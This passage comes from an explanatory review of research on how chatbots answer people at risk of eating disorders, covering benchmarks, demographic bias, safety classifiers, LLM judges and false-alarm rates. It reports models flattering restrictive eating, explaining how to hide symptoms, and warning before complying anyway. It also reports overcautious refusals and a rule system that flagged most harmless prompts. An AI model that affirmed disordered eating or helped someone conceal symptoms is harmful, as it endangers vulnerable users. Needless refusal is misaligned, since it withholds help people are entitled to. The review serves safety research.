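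Experiments show that agreement changes opinions and intentions, and medical records describe patients who became more ill while using chatbots, but no study cited here connects a chatbot's affirmation to a measured change in an eating disorder. The risk is still plausible enough to justify avoiding replies like A, particularly since reply B has so little downside for the user. Cheng's figures can't be used to estimate how much reply A harms patients.

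To study the question, researchers could recruit people with eating disorders who already use a chatbot, leave half of them with their usual model, and give the rest an equally warm version that does not endorse restricting food. This would avoid telling a chatbot to praise anyone's symptoms. The researchers would need to track slower changes as well as eating and weight. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article on chatbot safety, lists lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can develop even when a chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe.

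## How models answer people at risk of an eating disorder

No one has run a trial like that yet, so most of the evidence about chatbots and eating disorders comes from tests of what the models write. Researchers send messages that a person at risk might send, and clinicians or another model grade the replies. These tests can show how often models write the kinds of reply that clinicians worry about and what makes those replies more likely, but not whether a reply changes anyone's eating.

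### Recognising an illness on request

Chatbots are good at identifying an eating disorder when someone describes the symptoms and asks what is wrong. In *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition*, Linardon and Messer (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.4 a description of a person with a restrictive eating disorder, varying whether the person's weight was low, average or higher. They repeated the prompts 20 times and compared the answers with published answers from clinicians.

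| Weight of the person described | ChatGPT saw a possible eating disorder | Clinicians did | ChatGPT recommended specialist treatment | Clinicians did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 47% | 100% | 35% |
| Average | 100% | 21% | 100% | 19% |
| Higher | 90% | 16% | 100% | 17% |

A second description was of someone with binge-eating disorder. ChatGPT named the illness every time, compared with 59% of members of the public. Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 gave results similar to ChatGPT's.

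ChatGPT did far better than the clinicians, although 20 answers from one model are more like one opinion repeated than the opinions of 20 people. The task was also easier than spotting risk in ordinary conversation, because the written case put all the symptoms in one place and the question made it clear that something was wrong. The invented user who is proud of skipping meals mentions one possible symptom while talking about a busy week and doesn't ask about it. If models handle that user badly, a lack of knowledge about eating disorders is unlikely to be the reason.

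### Conversations written by clinicians

mpathic, a Seattle company that tests AI models for dangerous replies, introduced a group of tests named mPACT in *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026). The tests have separate parts for suicide, eating disorders and misinformation. Licensed clinicians wrote scenarios that contained both open and subtle signs of risk, and trained clinicians scored the models on whether they detected the risk, understood it and responded well. The same reply could earn credit for helpful behaviour and lose credit for harmful behaviour, and more dangerous scenarios counted for more.

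Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the company tested six major models on suicide and eating disorders. The suicide tests were 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. In the eating-disorder tests, users sometimes presented their symptoms as dieting, discipline, fitness or efforts to be healthier, much as the invented user does.

Every model did worse on eating disorders than on suicide. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, the eating-disorder results clustered around a neutral baseline, which probably means helpful and harmful behaviour roughly cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall result and the lowest rate of harmful behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded better to obvious danger than to subtle signs.

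GPT-5.2 was the best model at avoiding harm in the suicide conversations. In the eating-disorder conversations, it was strong on support but also the most likely to give harmful or risky information. Safety training for one condition may therefore do little to make a model safer for another. Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that reviews technology for families, had reached a similar view after testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on teenagers' mental health. It found that responses to suicidal thinking had improved significantly because companies had concentrated on it, but that the systems remained unsafe across the wider range of conditions that young people have.

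One reply in the mPACT tests closely resembled reply A. A user mentioned in passing a use of medicine that a clinician would immediately recognise as disordered eating. The model called it a "smart mom move" and asked for the brand name. In another conversation, a model gave detailed instructions for concealing a symptom. A good content filter should catch those instructions, but the first reply looks harmless unless the filter also takes the user's message into account.

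Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and one of mpathic's founders, blames models' habit of agreeing with users to be helpful. She told Axios that their advice also tends to get worse as conversations get longer. Length alone can't explain why models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, since both parts used long conversations. But the scenarios differed, and the eating-disorder ones may have been harder.

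The announcement ranks the models without giving their scores, so readers can't tell how much they differed. mpathic also has a commercial interest in the results. The leading AI companies pay it for advice on their models' behaviour, and it acknowledges that some of its clients' models may have been in the tests, though it doesn't name the clients. It says it applies the same standards to everyone, but it has reason both to flatter its clients and to find problems it can help fix.

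The announcement lists Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft among its independent endorsers. She helped develop Tessa and is also an author of the next test described here. Few specialists work on this subject, so agreement between their studies is weaker confirmation than it would be in a larger field.

### Real questions, with and without a profile

*Safer for Whom?* tested three recent models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It used 97 questions that people had posted on an online forum, chosen at random. The paper describes the forum in one place as a support forum and in another as a pro-anorexia community.

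Each model received every question once on its own and 16 times preceded by a short profile written like a social media biography. Each profile gave two of three facts (race, gender and BMI), along with details such as a favourite game or a pet. About 70% of the profiles also indicated an eating disorder, for instance by mentioning a relapse. Each model received 1,649 prompts in total, and any difference between its replies to the same question had to come from the profile or from chance.

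An LLM judge rated every reply in the seven categories of risk from Winecoff and Klyman's interviews. A reply earned two points in a category for low risk, one for medium risk and none for high risk:

safety score = points earned across the seven categories / 14

A reply that was high-risk in one category and low-risk in the other six would score 12/14, or 86%, so a model could average more than 80% while making a serious mistake in nearly every reply. The timetable without meals might lose only one point, for ignoring a worrying remark, and score 93%.

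With profiles, GLM averaged 82.8%, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%. Without them, the scores were six to eight points lower, and high-risk ratings were about twice as common. Qwen with a profile was still less safe than either of the other models without one.

Many of the questions contained signs that a clinician would notice, such as the slang of eating-disorder communities or a mention of the writer's weight, but the models evidently missed many of them. Plain statements worked much better, and profiles that indicated an eating disorder raised the scores by 10 to 14 points, roughly as much as moving one category from high risk to low. Most profiles contained such a statement, so these statements seem to account for nearly all of the average improvement. They are little help to people who do not know they are ill or would rather not say.

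The models scored worst on general health advice and on encouraging disordered behaviour. They scored best on not helping users conceal symptoms, but most of the questions probably did not ask for such help, which would have made a good score easy.

When the profile mentioned an eating disorder, all three models did worse in one category, which covered narrow or stereotyped views of who becomes ill. The researchers attribute this to the models becoming more careful about advice but still not correcting the misconceptions in users' questions. The scoring may also have contributed, because a reply could lose points for overlooking an illness in someone who did not fit the stereotype, and without a profile there was usually less to overlook.

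Outright refusals made up 0.04% of the replies, or about two out of 4,947. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it was flat and impersonal, with no real engagement, so the figure leaves out replies that declined more considerately. If a model declined to write a diet plan but explained why and asked how the user was coping, the judge would rate the reply low-risk. Bare refusals, the coldest version of reply C, seem to have almost disappeared from these models.

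The scores may somewhat understate the risk, since the judge was more often too lenient than too strict when the researchers compared it with a clinician. The test also covered only the first reply in a conversation. The researchers had tried longer exchanges, but the simulated users drifted from the original question. The researchers also told the models to keep each answer to 150 words, which leaves little room for a careful response.

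More seriously, the test had no questions from people without an eating disorder, so it could not detect excessive caution. In the health advice category, a reply that gave standard public guidance without a warning earned only half marks, even if nothing suggested the user was vulnerable. A model could raise its score by treating everyone who asks about food as a patient, the behaviour that supporters of affirming replies object to.

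### Models that refuse

Older models refused much more often in tests reported in *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 11,712 short prompts and sent them all to three small models released in 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2. Each prompt combined a sentence of context with a request. The context was either neutral, with a user who wanted to eat well or lose weight, or risky, with a user who named an eating disorder, claimed medical authority or asked on behalf of a friend. The requests were either ordinary, such as what to eat today or whether butter was allowed, or risky, such as a very restrictive meal plan.

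The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused completely.

| Context | Request | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Ordinary | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral | Risky | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| Risky | Ordinary | 94% | 46% | 46% |
| Risky | Risky | 83% | 97% | 70% |

As in *Safer for Whom?*, an explicit mention of an eating disorder made a large difference. Gemma went from answering almost everything to refusing almost everything. These refusal rates are not comparable with the 0.04% above, because Pucci and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal if it gently sent the user to a doctor or a support organisation without giving advice.

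Pucci and colleagues conclude that none of the models consistently refuses when any advice would be unsafe. The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because most of the requests labelled risky asked whether the user could eat something that is not food. The paper's templates imply that this was true of 240 of the 264 risky requests in neutral contexts. A model that replied "No, that isn't safe to eat" was counted as not refusing because it had answered the question, even though that was the appropriate reply.

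The more informative ratings come from an eating-disorder specialist, one of the paper's authors, who judged 268 of the replies safe or unsafe. The paper's full results show that 153 of the 268 (57%) were safe. The paper also states that only 44.7% of the replies were safe, but that figure fits only the 208 that gave advice.

The specialist judged all 60 complete refusals safe, partly because the team had deliberately included situations in which clinicians would consider any compliance unsafe. "Safe" here means that a reply contained nothing harmful, and it may still have been useless. Other specialists the team consulted warned that pointing to official resources may not be enough for someone who is isolated and looking for validation.

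Qwen did worst on ordinary requests from users who had revealed a risk. The specialist judged 21 of its 23 replies to these requests unsafe, a higher proportion than for the risky requests. Many of these users asked for permission, with questions such as "Can I eat butter?" They can turn a kind answer that mentions fat content and moderation into another rule, and even a simple yes can encourage them to keep checking, much as reassurance does in OCD.

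But a refusal could also do harm, because someone already afraid of butter might conclude that it really is dangerous. A therapist would more likely ask why butter feels forbidden. The test could not reward a model for asking that instead of refusing.

The specialist also found unsafe advice in replies to neutral users, who made ordinary requests and revealed no sign of risk. Seven of Llama's 23 replies to these users were unsafe, as were seven of Gemma's and one of Qwen's. The specialist criticised them for focusing on calories and sorting foods into good and bad. Plenty of dietitians and public health leaflets do the same, so the standard was strict.

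The sample does not represent the models' usual behaviour. Qwen refused about half of the full set of prompts but none of the 89 in its share of the sample. The specialist's percentages therefore describe only these 268 replies and are not error rates for the three models.

### Warnings, authority and the name of the illness

Pucci and colleagues were particularly concerned about replies that warn the user and then comply. A reply might begin by declining to give dietary advice to someone with an eating disorder, recommend a specialist, and then provide a meal plan anyway. The warning makes the reply seem responsible. Ten of the 268 replies followed this pattern.

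Only 0.24% of replies in the full set were counted as giving a token warning followed by the requested advice, but the definition was narrow. A reply that simply recommended a doctor before answering counted as ordinary compliance, so this pattern may be much more common in everyday use.

Claiming medical authority does not seem to have made Qwen more compliant, although the paper reports that it did. Qwen complied with 94% of the prompts that falsely claimed authority and 48% of those that didn't, but the two groups contained different requests. Only the prompts without a false claim included questions asking permission to eat a particular food, which Qwen refused most often. For meal suggestions and plans alone, the paper's figures imply that Qwen complied about 98% of the time when the user claimed no authority.

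Llama's refusal rate also varied with the name used for the illness. It refused 82% of prompts that named "anorexia nervosa" and 73% of otherwise identical prompts that said "anorexia", which is the same illness. It refused only 41% of prompts that named binge-eating disorder. The researchers suggest that models protect people better when the name of their illness is well known. That may be part of the explanation, but Llama refused prompts about orthorexia, a fixation on healthy eating, as often as those about bulimia, which is a more familiar term.

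### Body size, gender and race

*Safer for Whom?* found the biggest difference in safety between users with a low BMI and users with a high BMI. Gemma and GLM scored about 15 points higher for safety when replying to users with a low BMI, and Qwen scored about 25 points higher. Women got safer replies than men, and White users got safer replies than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally under five points. Safety scores did not differ significantly between Black and Asian users.

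The researchers think the models rely on a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) describes a study that supports this. When researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for realistic pictures of people with eating disorders, every picture showed a young White woman. When they asked it to avoid clichés, the people varied much more in age, gender, race and body shape.

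The gap by body size is harder to interpret than the researchers suggest. Every low-BMI profile described someone who was underweight and wanted to weigh less. That is a medical warning sign, and a good doctor would also be more alarmed by it than by a larger person's wish to lose weight. Some of the 15-to-25-point gap therefore reflects a real difference in risk. The rest may well be bias, since all the questions came from an eating-disorder forum and most of the larger users had also mentioned an illness.

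Linardon and Messer made a fairer comparison by describing the same symptoms in people of different sizes. They found little sign of bias in ChatGPT, which recommended specialist treatment every time. Human clinicians recognised the illness about three times as often in the low-weight version as in the higher-weight one. Even so, a model that recognises anorexia in a larger person when someone asks for a diagnosis may still give that person a diet when they ask for one.

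The smaller gaps could come partly from the scoring in the category for stereotyped views. Replies to men or Black users could lose points there for overlooking an unusual case, but replies to White women hardly could. Each point is worth seven percentage points on a reply, so it would not take many such deductions to produce an average gap of a few percentage points.

Another experiment found differences that the stereotype does not predict. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 short case descriptions and asked ten models, mostly from older generations and including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, for the most likely diagnosis. The descriptions in each matched pair used identical wording for the symptoms and differed in only one personal characteristic.

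When the symptoms clearly indicated anorexia, the models almost always diagnosed it, whoever the patient was. When the symptoms were ambiguous, they diagnosed anorexia in about 24% of cases, and the rate varied widely with the patient's background. The table lists these results with those of the other studies.

| Study | What it measured | Body size | Gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
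| *Safer for Whom?* | Safety of replies | Low BMI about 15 to 25 points safer | Women slightly safer | White users slightly safer than Black or Asian users |
| Linardon and Messer | Recognition of an eating disorder | Little difference | – | – |
| McCalla and colleagues | Diagnosis of anorexia in ambiguous cases | – | Men 30%, women 18% | Asian 46%, White 25%, Black 16%, Latine 7% |
| Pucci and colleagues | Complete refusals by Llama 3.1 | – | Men 67%, women 57%, non-binary people 47% | – |

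In the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed anorexia more often in men than in women, and more often in Asian patients than in White ones. Both results contradict the stereotype that people with anorexia are thin White women. The models diagnosed anorexia less often in Black and Latine patients than in White ones, which fits the stereotype. They instead diagnosed major depression in 62% of cases with Black patients and 71% with Latine patients, compared with 25% with White patients.

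Anorexia may not have been the right answer in these cases. One description mentioned weight loss, a poor appetite and social withdrawal, but no worry about body image, and a careful psychiatrist might well consider depression first. The differences between groups are still hard to defend, because the symptoms were the same. McCalla and colleagues also allowed only one diagnosis and no explanation in each answer, so a slight preference for one illness could look like a firm judgement.

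Gender also affected refusals in Pucci's test, at least for Llama, which refused men most often, then women, then non-binary people. If refusals are safer, men got the most protection from Llama but slightly less than women from the models in *Safer for Whom?* A user's identity can therefore change the reply, but the studies differ on which users are worse off, which probably depends on the model and the task. A developer who corrected for one stereotype could easily leave the other differences in place.

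### Comparisons with human support

A flawed chatbot reply may still be better than what the user would otherwise have received. In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) collected 3,634 posts from eating-disorder communities on Reddit and 22,359 human replies written before the COVID-19 pandemic. They then had versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral reply to the same posts in the role of a supportive peer.

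The models' replies were generally longer and more polite than the human ones, but also more repetitive and less creative. Clinicians examined 100 of the models' replies and found harmful content in replies from all four models, to varying degrees. Some replies seemed to reinforce disordered eating or treated weight loss as desirable. Others missed emotional cues or gave health advice that was too general for the person asking.

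The clinicians did not review the human replies, so the study can't show whether the models were more harmful than the people they might replace. Many of those people had eating disorders themselves, and members of such communities sometimes praise one another for restricting food. The models' replies could have been less harmful than those of many members, even if they were worse than a thoughtful member's.

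Some tests have been much more favourable. *Exploring Chatgpt as a digital social support tool for bulimia nervosa* (Vuraloğlu, Malas and Malas, 2026) tested ChatGPT on 32 scenarios based on a questionnaire about bulimia. A psychiatrist and a psychologist rated the replies from 1 to 5 for four kinds of support. According to Linardon, the replies averaged 5.0 for information, 4.3 for emotional support and 4.3 for appraisal, which includes feedback and affirmation, but only 1.9 for practical help, such as access to services.

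Some of the qualities that earn high ratings here are ones that worry other researchers. A warm, affirming reply full of advice would do well on all three of the high-scoring measures, even if the advice didn't suit the person. The perfect score for information in all 32 scenarios suggests that the raters were judging whether ChatGPT had provided information, not whether it might do harm. The scenarios were also about symptoms of bulimia, so ChatGPT did not have to work out that anything was wrong.

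Models also seem to do well when a parent is asking. Linardon describes a specialised system that gave families guidance based on an established treatment for anorexia. Raters judged 92% of its answers to 477 invented questions appropriate. A parent who asks how to support a child through a meal wants the child to eat, so agreeing with the parent is consistent with the treatment.

### Which models the tests cover

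Companies replace chatbots faster than research on them appears. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025) invented ten users aged 10 to 15, including two who were underweight and wanted to lose weight in secret. Posing as each user, they held one conversation with ChatGPT 3.5 and one with Claude Instant. When the invented users kept asking how to lose weight quickly, the chatbots validated the wish and then explained why acting on it was a bad idea. They also gave advice on managing weight, presented as healthy living, and did not ask for more information about the user.

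The researchers recorded the conversations that showed this combination of sympathy, mild discouragement and diet advice between December 2023 and January 2024. Both models were long out of date by the time the paper came out in December 2025. The models in Pucci's test were also about two years old at publication, and the team chose small models that anyone could run, partly so that other researchers could repeat the work.

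*Safer for Whom?* (November 2026) used much newer models but left out the commercial chatbots that most people use. The mPACT tests and Linardon and Messer's study included commercial models, but only from the generations of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 or earlier. None of the tests described here covers the leading commercial models of autumn 2026.

Those models may do better, but size alone would not guarantee it. GLM-5.2 is about 25 times as large as Gemma 4 but scored only three points higher. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are similar in size, yet their scores differed by about 12 points. Qwen was also the least cautious family overall in Pucci's test of older models, which suggests a developer's choices can matter more than a model's size or age.

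The tests of downloadable models are also limited as evidence about filters, because the researchers ran the models without the classifiers and extra instructions that a company may add to its own chatbot. The results show what the models tend to write, but a filter might have stopped some of it before a user could read it.

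## Whether software can recognise harmful affirmation

To stop harmful replies, a filter must distinguish them from harmless ones. Researchers have measured how well word lists, classifiers and LLM judges do this, but mostly for suicide and self-harm, where the danger is usually more obvious than in reply A.

### Word lists

"Food noise" usually means persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. *Food Noise & False Safety* also uses the term for diet-focused language in chatbot replies that may feed such thoughts, and calls this language "a useful proxy for safety". The team listed words and phrases about dieting, restriction, quantities, cooking methods, popular "healthy" foods and times of day, then counted how often they appeared in the models' replies.

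The lists include words such as "fresh", "natural" and "broccoli", so most answers about food contain a few. When users who showed no sign of risk asked ordinary questions, about 9% of the words in each model's answers were on the lists. Yet the specialist's sample had seven unsafe replies each from Gemma and Llama and one from Qwen, which suggests that diet language is a poor proxy for how safe a model is.

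Qwen's results for other kinds of prompt do not support the claim either. The table compares the specialist's verdicts on the sample with the share of listed words in Qwen's answers to the full set of prompts.

| Context | Request | Words on the lists | Replies judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Ordinary | 9.1% | 1 of 23 |
| Neutral | Risky | 6.2% | 15 of 21 |
| Risky | Ordinary | 10.1% | 21 of 23 |
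| Risky | Risky | 6.5% | 15 of 22 |

The least safe group of replies had the most diet language, but the safest group came a close second. The comparison is rough because the sample and the full set may contain different mixes of questions. A proper test would compare the word counts with the verdicts reply by reply.

Including refusals makes the proxy look better, because they contain few food words and the specialist always judged them safe. But the lists are then mainly detecting refusals, and simple rules can do that directly. The team's refusal detector matched the human labels for 267 of 268 replies, although the team had developed its rules on the same replies.

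Word lists also produce odd matches. Llama refused nearly 97% of the prompts in which both context and request were risky, yet about 15% of its replies to them mentioned a time of day. Most of those matches must have been in refusals, and they may just be helpline opening hours. The same list would flag the weekly timetable whether or not it included meals, but would match nothing in reply A.

### Classifiers

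A detector's accuracy has two measures, sensitivity (the share of harmful cases it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it does not flag).

General safety classifiers vary widely in how well they detect risk that builds up over a conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested two of them on such conversations, and both were almost perfect when the conversations were computer-generated. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored a risky conversation higher than a harmless one 99.7% of the time, but a small version of Llama Guard 3 did so only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test covered risk in general, so Qwen3Guard's result is weak evidence of whether it would detect praise for skipping meals.

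Specialised classifiers can do better than general-purpose safeguards in conversations about mental health. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and Pombal, 2026) reports that its classifiers raised fewer false alarms when set to catch most real cases. Sword Health, which developed MindGuard, had ten psychologists play patients in conversations with a chatbot, and psychologists then labelled each turn. The company warns that treating every intense emotion as a danger disrupts rapport and makes people less willing to confide.

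*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the same company, describes a working system more fully. A classifier reads each new message together with the conversation so far. If it flags a risk that the user may harm themselves or someone else, a second model checks whether the danger is real or the user is exaggerating, speaking in metaphors or describing the past. If the second model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot clinical guidance for its reply.

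Five psychologists labelled 662 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients and found risk in three-quarters of them. The system's sensitivity was 92% and its specificity 85%, and its accuracy did not fall significantly in longer conversations. On average, it first flagged risk within about two turns of the psychologists, and usually at the same turn. When the psychologists disagreed about the timing, they also differed by about two turns.

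Recognising risk is harder with real users. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. A separate classifier scans users' messages to Ash for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. It missed 80 conversations in which clinicians found such thoughts or behaviour. In a random sample of 600 conversations, six contained such thoughts or behaviour, which suggests about 200 conversations in the whole set. The classifier would then have missed about two in five, although an estimate based on six conversations could be far off.

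In 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed, Ash itself detected the risk and offered crisis resources. One user explained a private code for self-harm and later used only the code. The classifier missed this because the later messages contained nothing explicit, but Ash interpreted the code correctly. The chatbot's own model may therefore be better at recognising risk than the separate system meant to protect users from its mistakes. However, this offers little reassurance if the same model also tends to agree with users.

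Both systems check the user's messages for danger but don't check the chatbot's replies for approval, so a cheerful remark about missed meals, followed by reply A, would probably pass through both.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can look for approval if someone writes instructions that describe it. The best evidence comes from *Safer for Whom?*, whose low agreement scores for stereotyped views (0.54) and concealment (0.62) came from comparing an LLM judge with a clinician. The study used weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

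kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In this version of kappa, confusing low risk with high risk counts four times as much as confusing low with medium. The overall kappa was 0.77, so the judge and the clinician disagreed 23% as much as they would by chance. Kappa was 0.79 for encouraging disordered behaviour, which is reply A's category.

The judge and the clinician gave the same rating in 74% of cases. The judge rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases (25% for concealment) and higher in 7%. If they always disagreed by one level, correcting the judge's ratings to match the clinician's would lower the models' average safety scores by five or six percentage points.

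The judge had also seen each user's question, while the clinician had seen only the replies. Some disagreements may come from this difference rather than from a mistake by the judge. In a reply like A, nobody can tell whether "real discipline" is dangerous praise without knowing what the user did. A fairer test would give several clinicians the whole exchange.

Clinicians also disagree with one another. In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) had four psychologists and a Claude model score the same therapy-style conversations. For each simulated patient, the researchers checked whether two scorers agreed on which of two chatbots had done better. Pairs of psychologists agreed 53 to 76% of the time, and the model agreed with individual psychologists 56 to 77% of the time. The model therefore agreed with the psychologists about as often as they agreed with each other, but that is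 a modest standard because chance agreement would be 50%. The study also measured overall quality and left out high-risk cases, so it does not show that the model can recognise harmful affirmation.

### Rules written by clinicians

Developers can ask a model for facts and apply fixed rules to the answers, instead of asking it for an overall verdict. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, using four rules for chatbot replies that two trainee clinical psychologists finalised. In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, one rule forbids the reply from giving a numerical target or affirming the behaviour, but always allows it to validate the emotion. Reply B follows this rule, but reply A breaks it if the software recognises the context.

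The two clinicians agreed on whether this rule was relevant for 85 of 94 messages (kappa = 0.72). But they did not label whether replies broke it, so the study can't show how accurately the software detects affirmation.

The results for another rule, on when a reply must include a crisis service, give reason for caution. Two methods used the same Llama model. In the rule-based method, the model answered factual questions and the rules were applied to its answers. In the other, the model judged the exchange directly. Of the 81 cases that the clinicians considered acceptable, the rule-based method wrongly flagged 48% and direct judgement 28%. Each method missed two of the 13 real violations.

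In a larger set, the judge also marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a US crisis number as needing to include one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether those 55 replies named a crisis service, it classified 54 as doing so. A model can therefore detect that a reply names a crisis service and still misapply a rule requiring one.

The rules make such errors easier to trace, but they handle uncertainty badly. When the model could not determine a fact, the system defaulted to the riskiest possibility. On 500 borderline health prompts, most of which were probably harmless, it blocked 16% of the replies and added a referral to 73%, leaving only 56 unchanged. Lyu and colleagues say the system is not ready for users.

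### Simulated patients

Many tests use a model to play the patient, because real conversations are private and hard to obtain. Pombal and colleagues found that these simulated patients often became caricatures. For example, a 60-year-old lawyer troubled by an old case sounded too ominous. Stricter instructions made the patients' style more realistic but made them too similar to one another. The psychologists also noticed that simulated patients confided quickly and accepted almost every suggestion.

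Such patients could make detectors look better than they are, because a simulated patient who announces every symptom is easier to recognise than someone who mentions a skipped lunch while talking about work. An overly cooperative patient also never argues that nothing is wrong, so the test does not show whether a chatbot that begins with reply B would later give in. Llama Guard's scores fell from near perfect to about 70% on conversations written by people, so the source of the test material can matter a great deal.

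### When real cases are rare

Severely vulnerable users, like harmful replies, are rare, so false alarms are again a problem. Suppose one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. These figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for harmful affirmation.

Among 30,000 conversations, 100 would involve a severely vulnerable user, and the detector would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 5% of the other 29,900, which is 1,495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,585 alarms, or about 6%, would be right.

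Catching every vulnerable user would barely help, because there would still be 1,495 false alarms. Raising specificity to 99% would help much more. It would cut false alarms to 299 and make 23% of alarms correct. The table applies the same calculation to the detectors described above. They look for different things, so the last column only illustrates what their error rates would mean if one case in 300 were real.

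| Detector | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | – | 90% | 95% | 6% |
| Areias and colleagues, whole system | Simulated conversations | 92% | 85% | 2% |
| Areias and colleagues, classifier alone | Single prompts | 89% | 90% | 3% |
| Areias and colleagues, with second check | Single prompts | 88% | 98% | 15% |
| Stamatis and colleagues, LLM judge | Real conversations | 100% (6 of 6) | 99% | 28% |
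| Lyu and colleagues, LLM judge | Single exchanges | 85% (11 of 13) | 72% | 1% |
| Lyu and colleagues, rules | Single exchanges | 85% (11 of 13) | 52% | 1% |

In the single-prompt test by Areias and colleagues, the second check removed more than four-fifths of the false alarms and missed only about one more real case in 100. Stamatis and colleagues got their high specificity partly by running the judge four times and counting a conversation only if at least three runs flagged it. At the 1% rate in their random sample, six of the judge's 11 alarms were correct.

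Where a detector is used matters as much as how it is designed. If one in three visitors to an eating-disorder charity's website were severely vulnerable, 90% of the alarms raised by the detector in the invented example would be correct. On a site like the one that hosted Tessa, it makes sense to be cautious with every visitor. A general chatbot that treated every flagged user as a patient would be wrong about most of them.

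### Harm that builds up over many messages

A detector that scores each message separately may never flag a user who turns down a dinner, gives up desserts and gets up early to exercise, because each of the chatbot's approving replies could score just below the threshold.

It helps if software can read the whole conversation, as Areias and colleagues' system does. But this user's remarks are spread over several weeks and may be in separate conversations. Software cannot detect that a goal weight is falling unless it has a record of the earlier goals.

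Repeated alarms can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. The detector in the invented example flags vulnerable users 18 times as often as others (90% against 5%), so each alarm multiplies the odds of vulnerability by 18:

- Before any alarm, the odds are 1 to 299, or about 0.3%.
- After one alarm, they are 18 to 299, or about 6%.
- After two, they are 324 to 299, or about 52%.
- After three, they are 5,832 to 299, or about 95%.

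This works only if the alarms are independent, and alarms about the same person rarely are. A keen cyclist who writes down every meal could trigger the detector every day for the same harmless reason. Three alarms would then be little more evidence than one, and a company that trusted the calculation would become very confident that a healthy person was at risk.

Longer records also reduce users' privacy. The company would store a guess that a user has an illness, which the user never disclosed and might not have, and anyone who obtained the records could read it. *Safer for Whom?* warns against using its findings to profile users or to infer diagnoses from demographic characteristics. People who hide an eating disorder out of shame may stop confiding in a chatbot if they learn that it is collecting evidence about them.

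The software also needs checking, which can mean strangers reading private conversations. In the Ash audit, users had consented to share their data for research, and the researchers kept the transcripts private because they were sensitive. Requiring consent protects users, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, so the results may not apply to the most secretive users.

A less intrusive approach would be to record the chatbot's behaviour instead of the user's. Software could count how often the chatbot had praised restriction in recent conversations and tell it to stop. The record would still reveal something about what the user had discussed, but the software would not have to estimate whether the user was ill. None of the studies described here tested this approach.

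### Responding to a weak signal

An alarm that is right 6% of the time is too unreliable to justify contacting relatives, closing an account or telling someone that they seem to have an eating disorder, because 94 of every 100 alarms would be about the wrong person. Even when the alarm is right, the user might feel rejected, as Marie did when MyFitnessPal closed her account.

Sending every doubtful case to a human would also fail. In the test by Lyu's team, people would have had to review 431 of the 500 borderline exchanges. Stamatis's team sent clinicians every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and the classifier had missed. Of these 276 conversations, 231 contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The clinicians could not sustain that workload, so the team raised the threshold for review.

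Companies can match the response to the strength of the evidence. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, distinguishes three cases. Some messages need no action. After some disclosures, the chatbot shows sources of help and continues the conversation, and in high-risk situations it blocks the reply. For possible disordered eating, the chatbot could take an even milder first step by withholding praise for restriction and asking an open question, as reply B does.

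There is some evidence that a system can change a reply in this way without making it cold. When Areias's system guided two chatbots, the estimated chance that psychologists would judge the response to risk appropriate rose from 63% to 89% for one and from 28% to 88% for the other. Ratings of rapport improved slightly for the second and did not change significantly for the first. The test involved suicide and violence, so a chatbot might be less graceful when the subject is food, which is subtler.

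If a healthy user loses only a compliment by getting reply B, a company does not need a detector to decide who should get it. It could train the model to answer everyone that way and reserve its detectors for stronger signs of danger and more intrusive responses.

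## Whether training models to agree less removes the harm

OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained their models to agree with users less readily, and both report large improvements. If the training worked well enough, a chatbot would give everyone reply B and a filter would rarely need to catch reply A. But the companies mostly measured general flattery and replies about suicide and delusions, so it is unclear how much replies about eating disorders have improved.

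### OpenAI's work with clinicians

For its October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad replies about suicide and self-harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania. Clinicians wrote ideal replies to difficult messages and rated replies from different models. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 further and measured the change in three ways.

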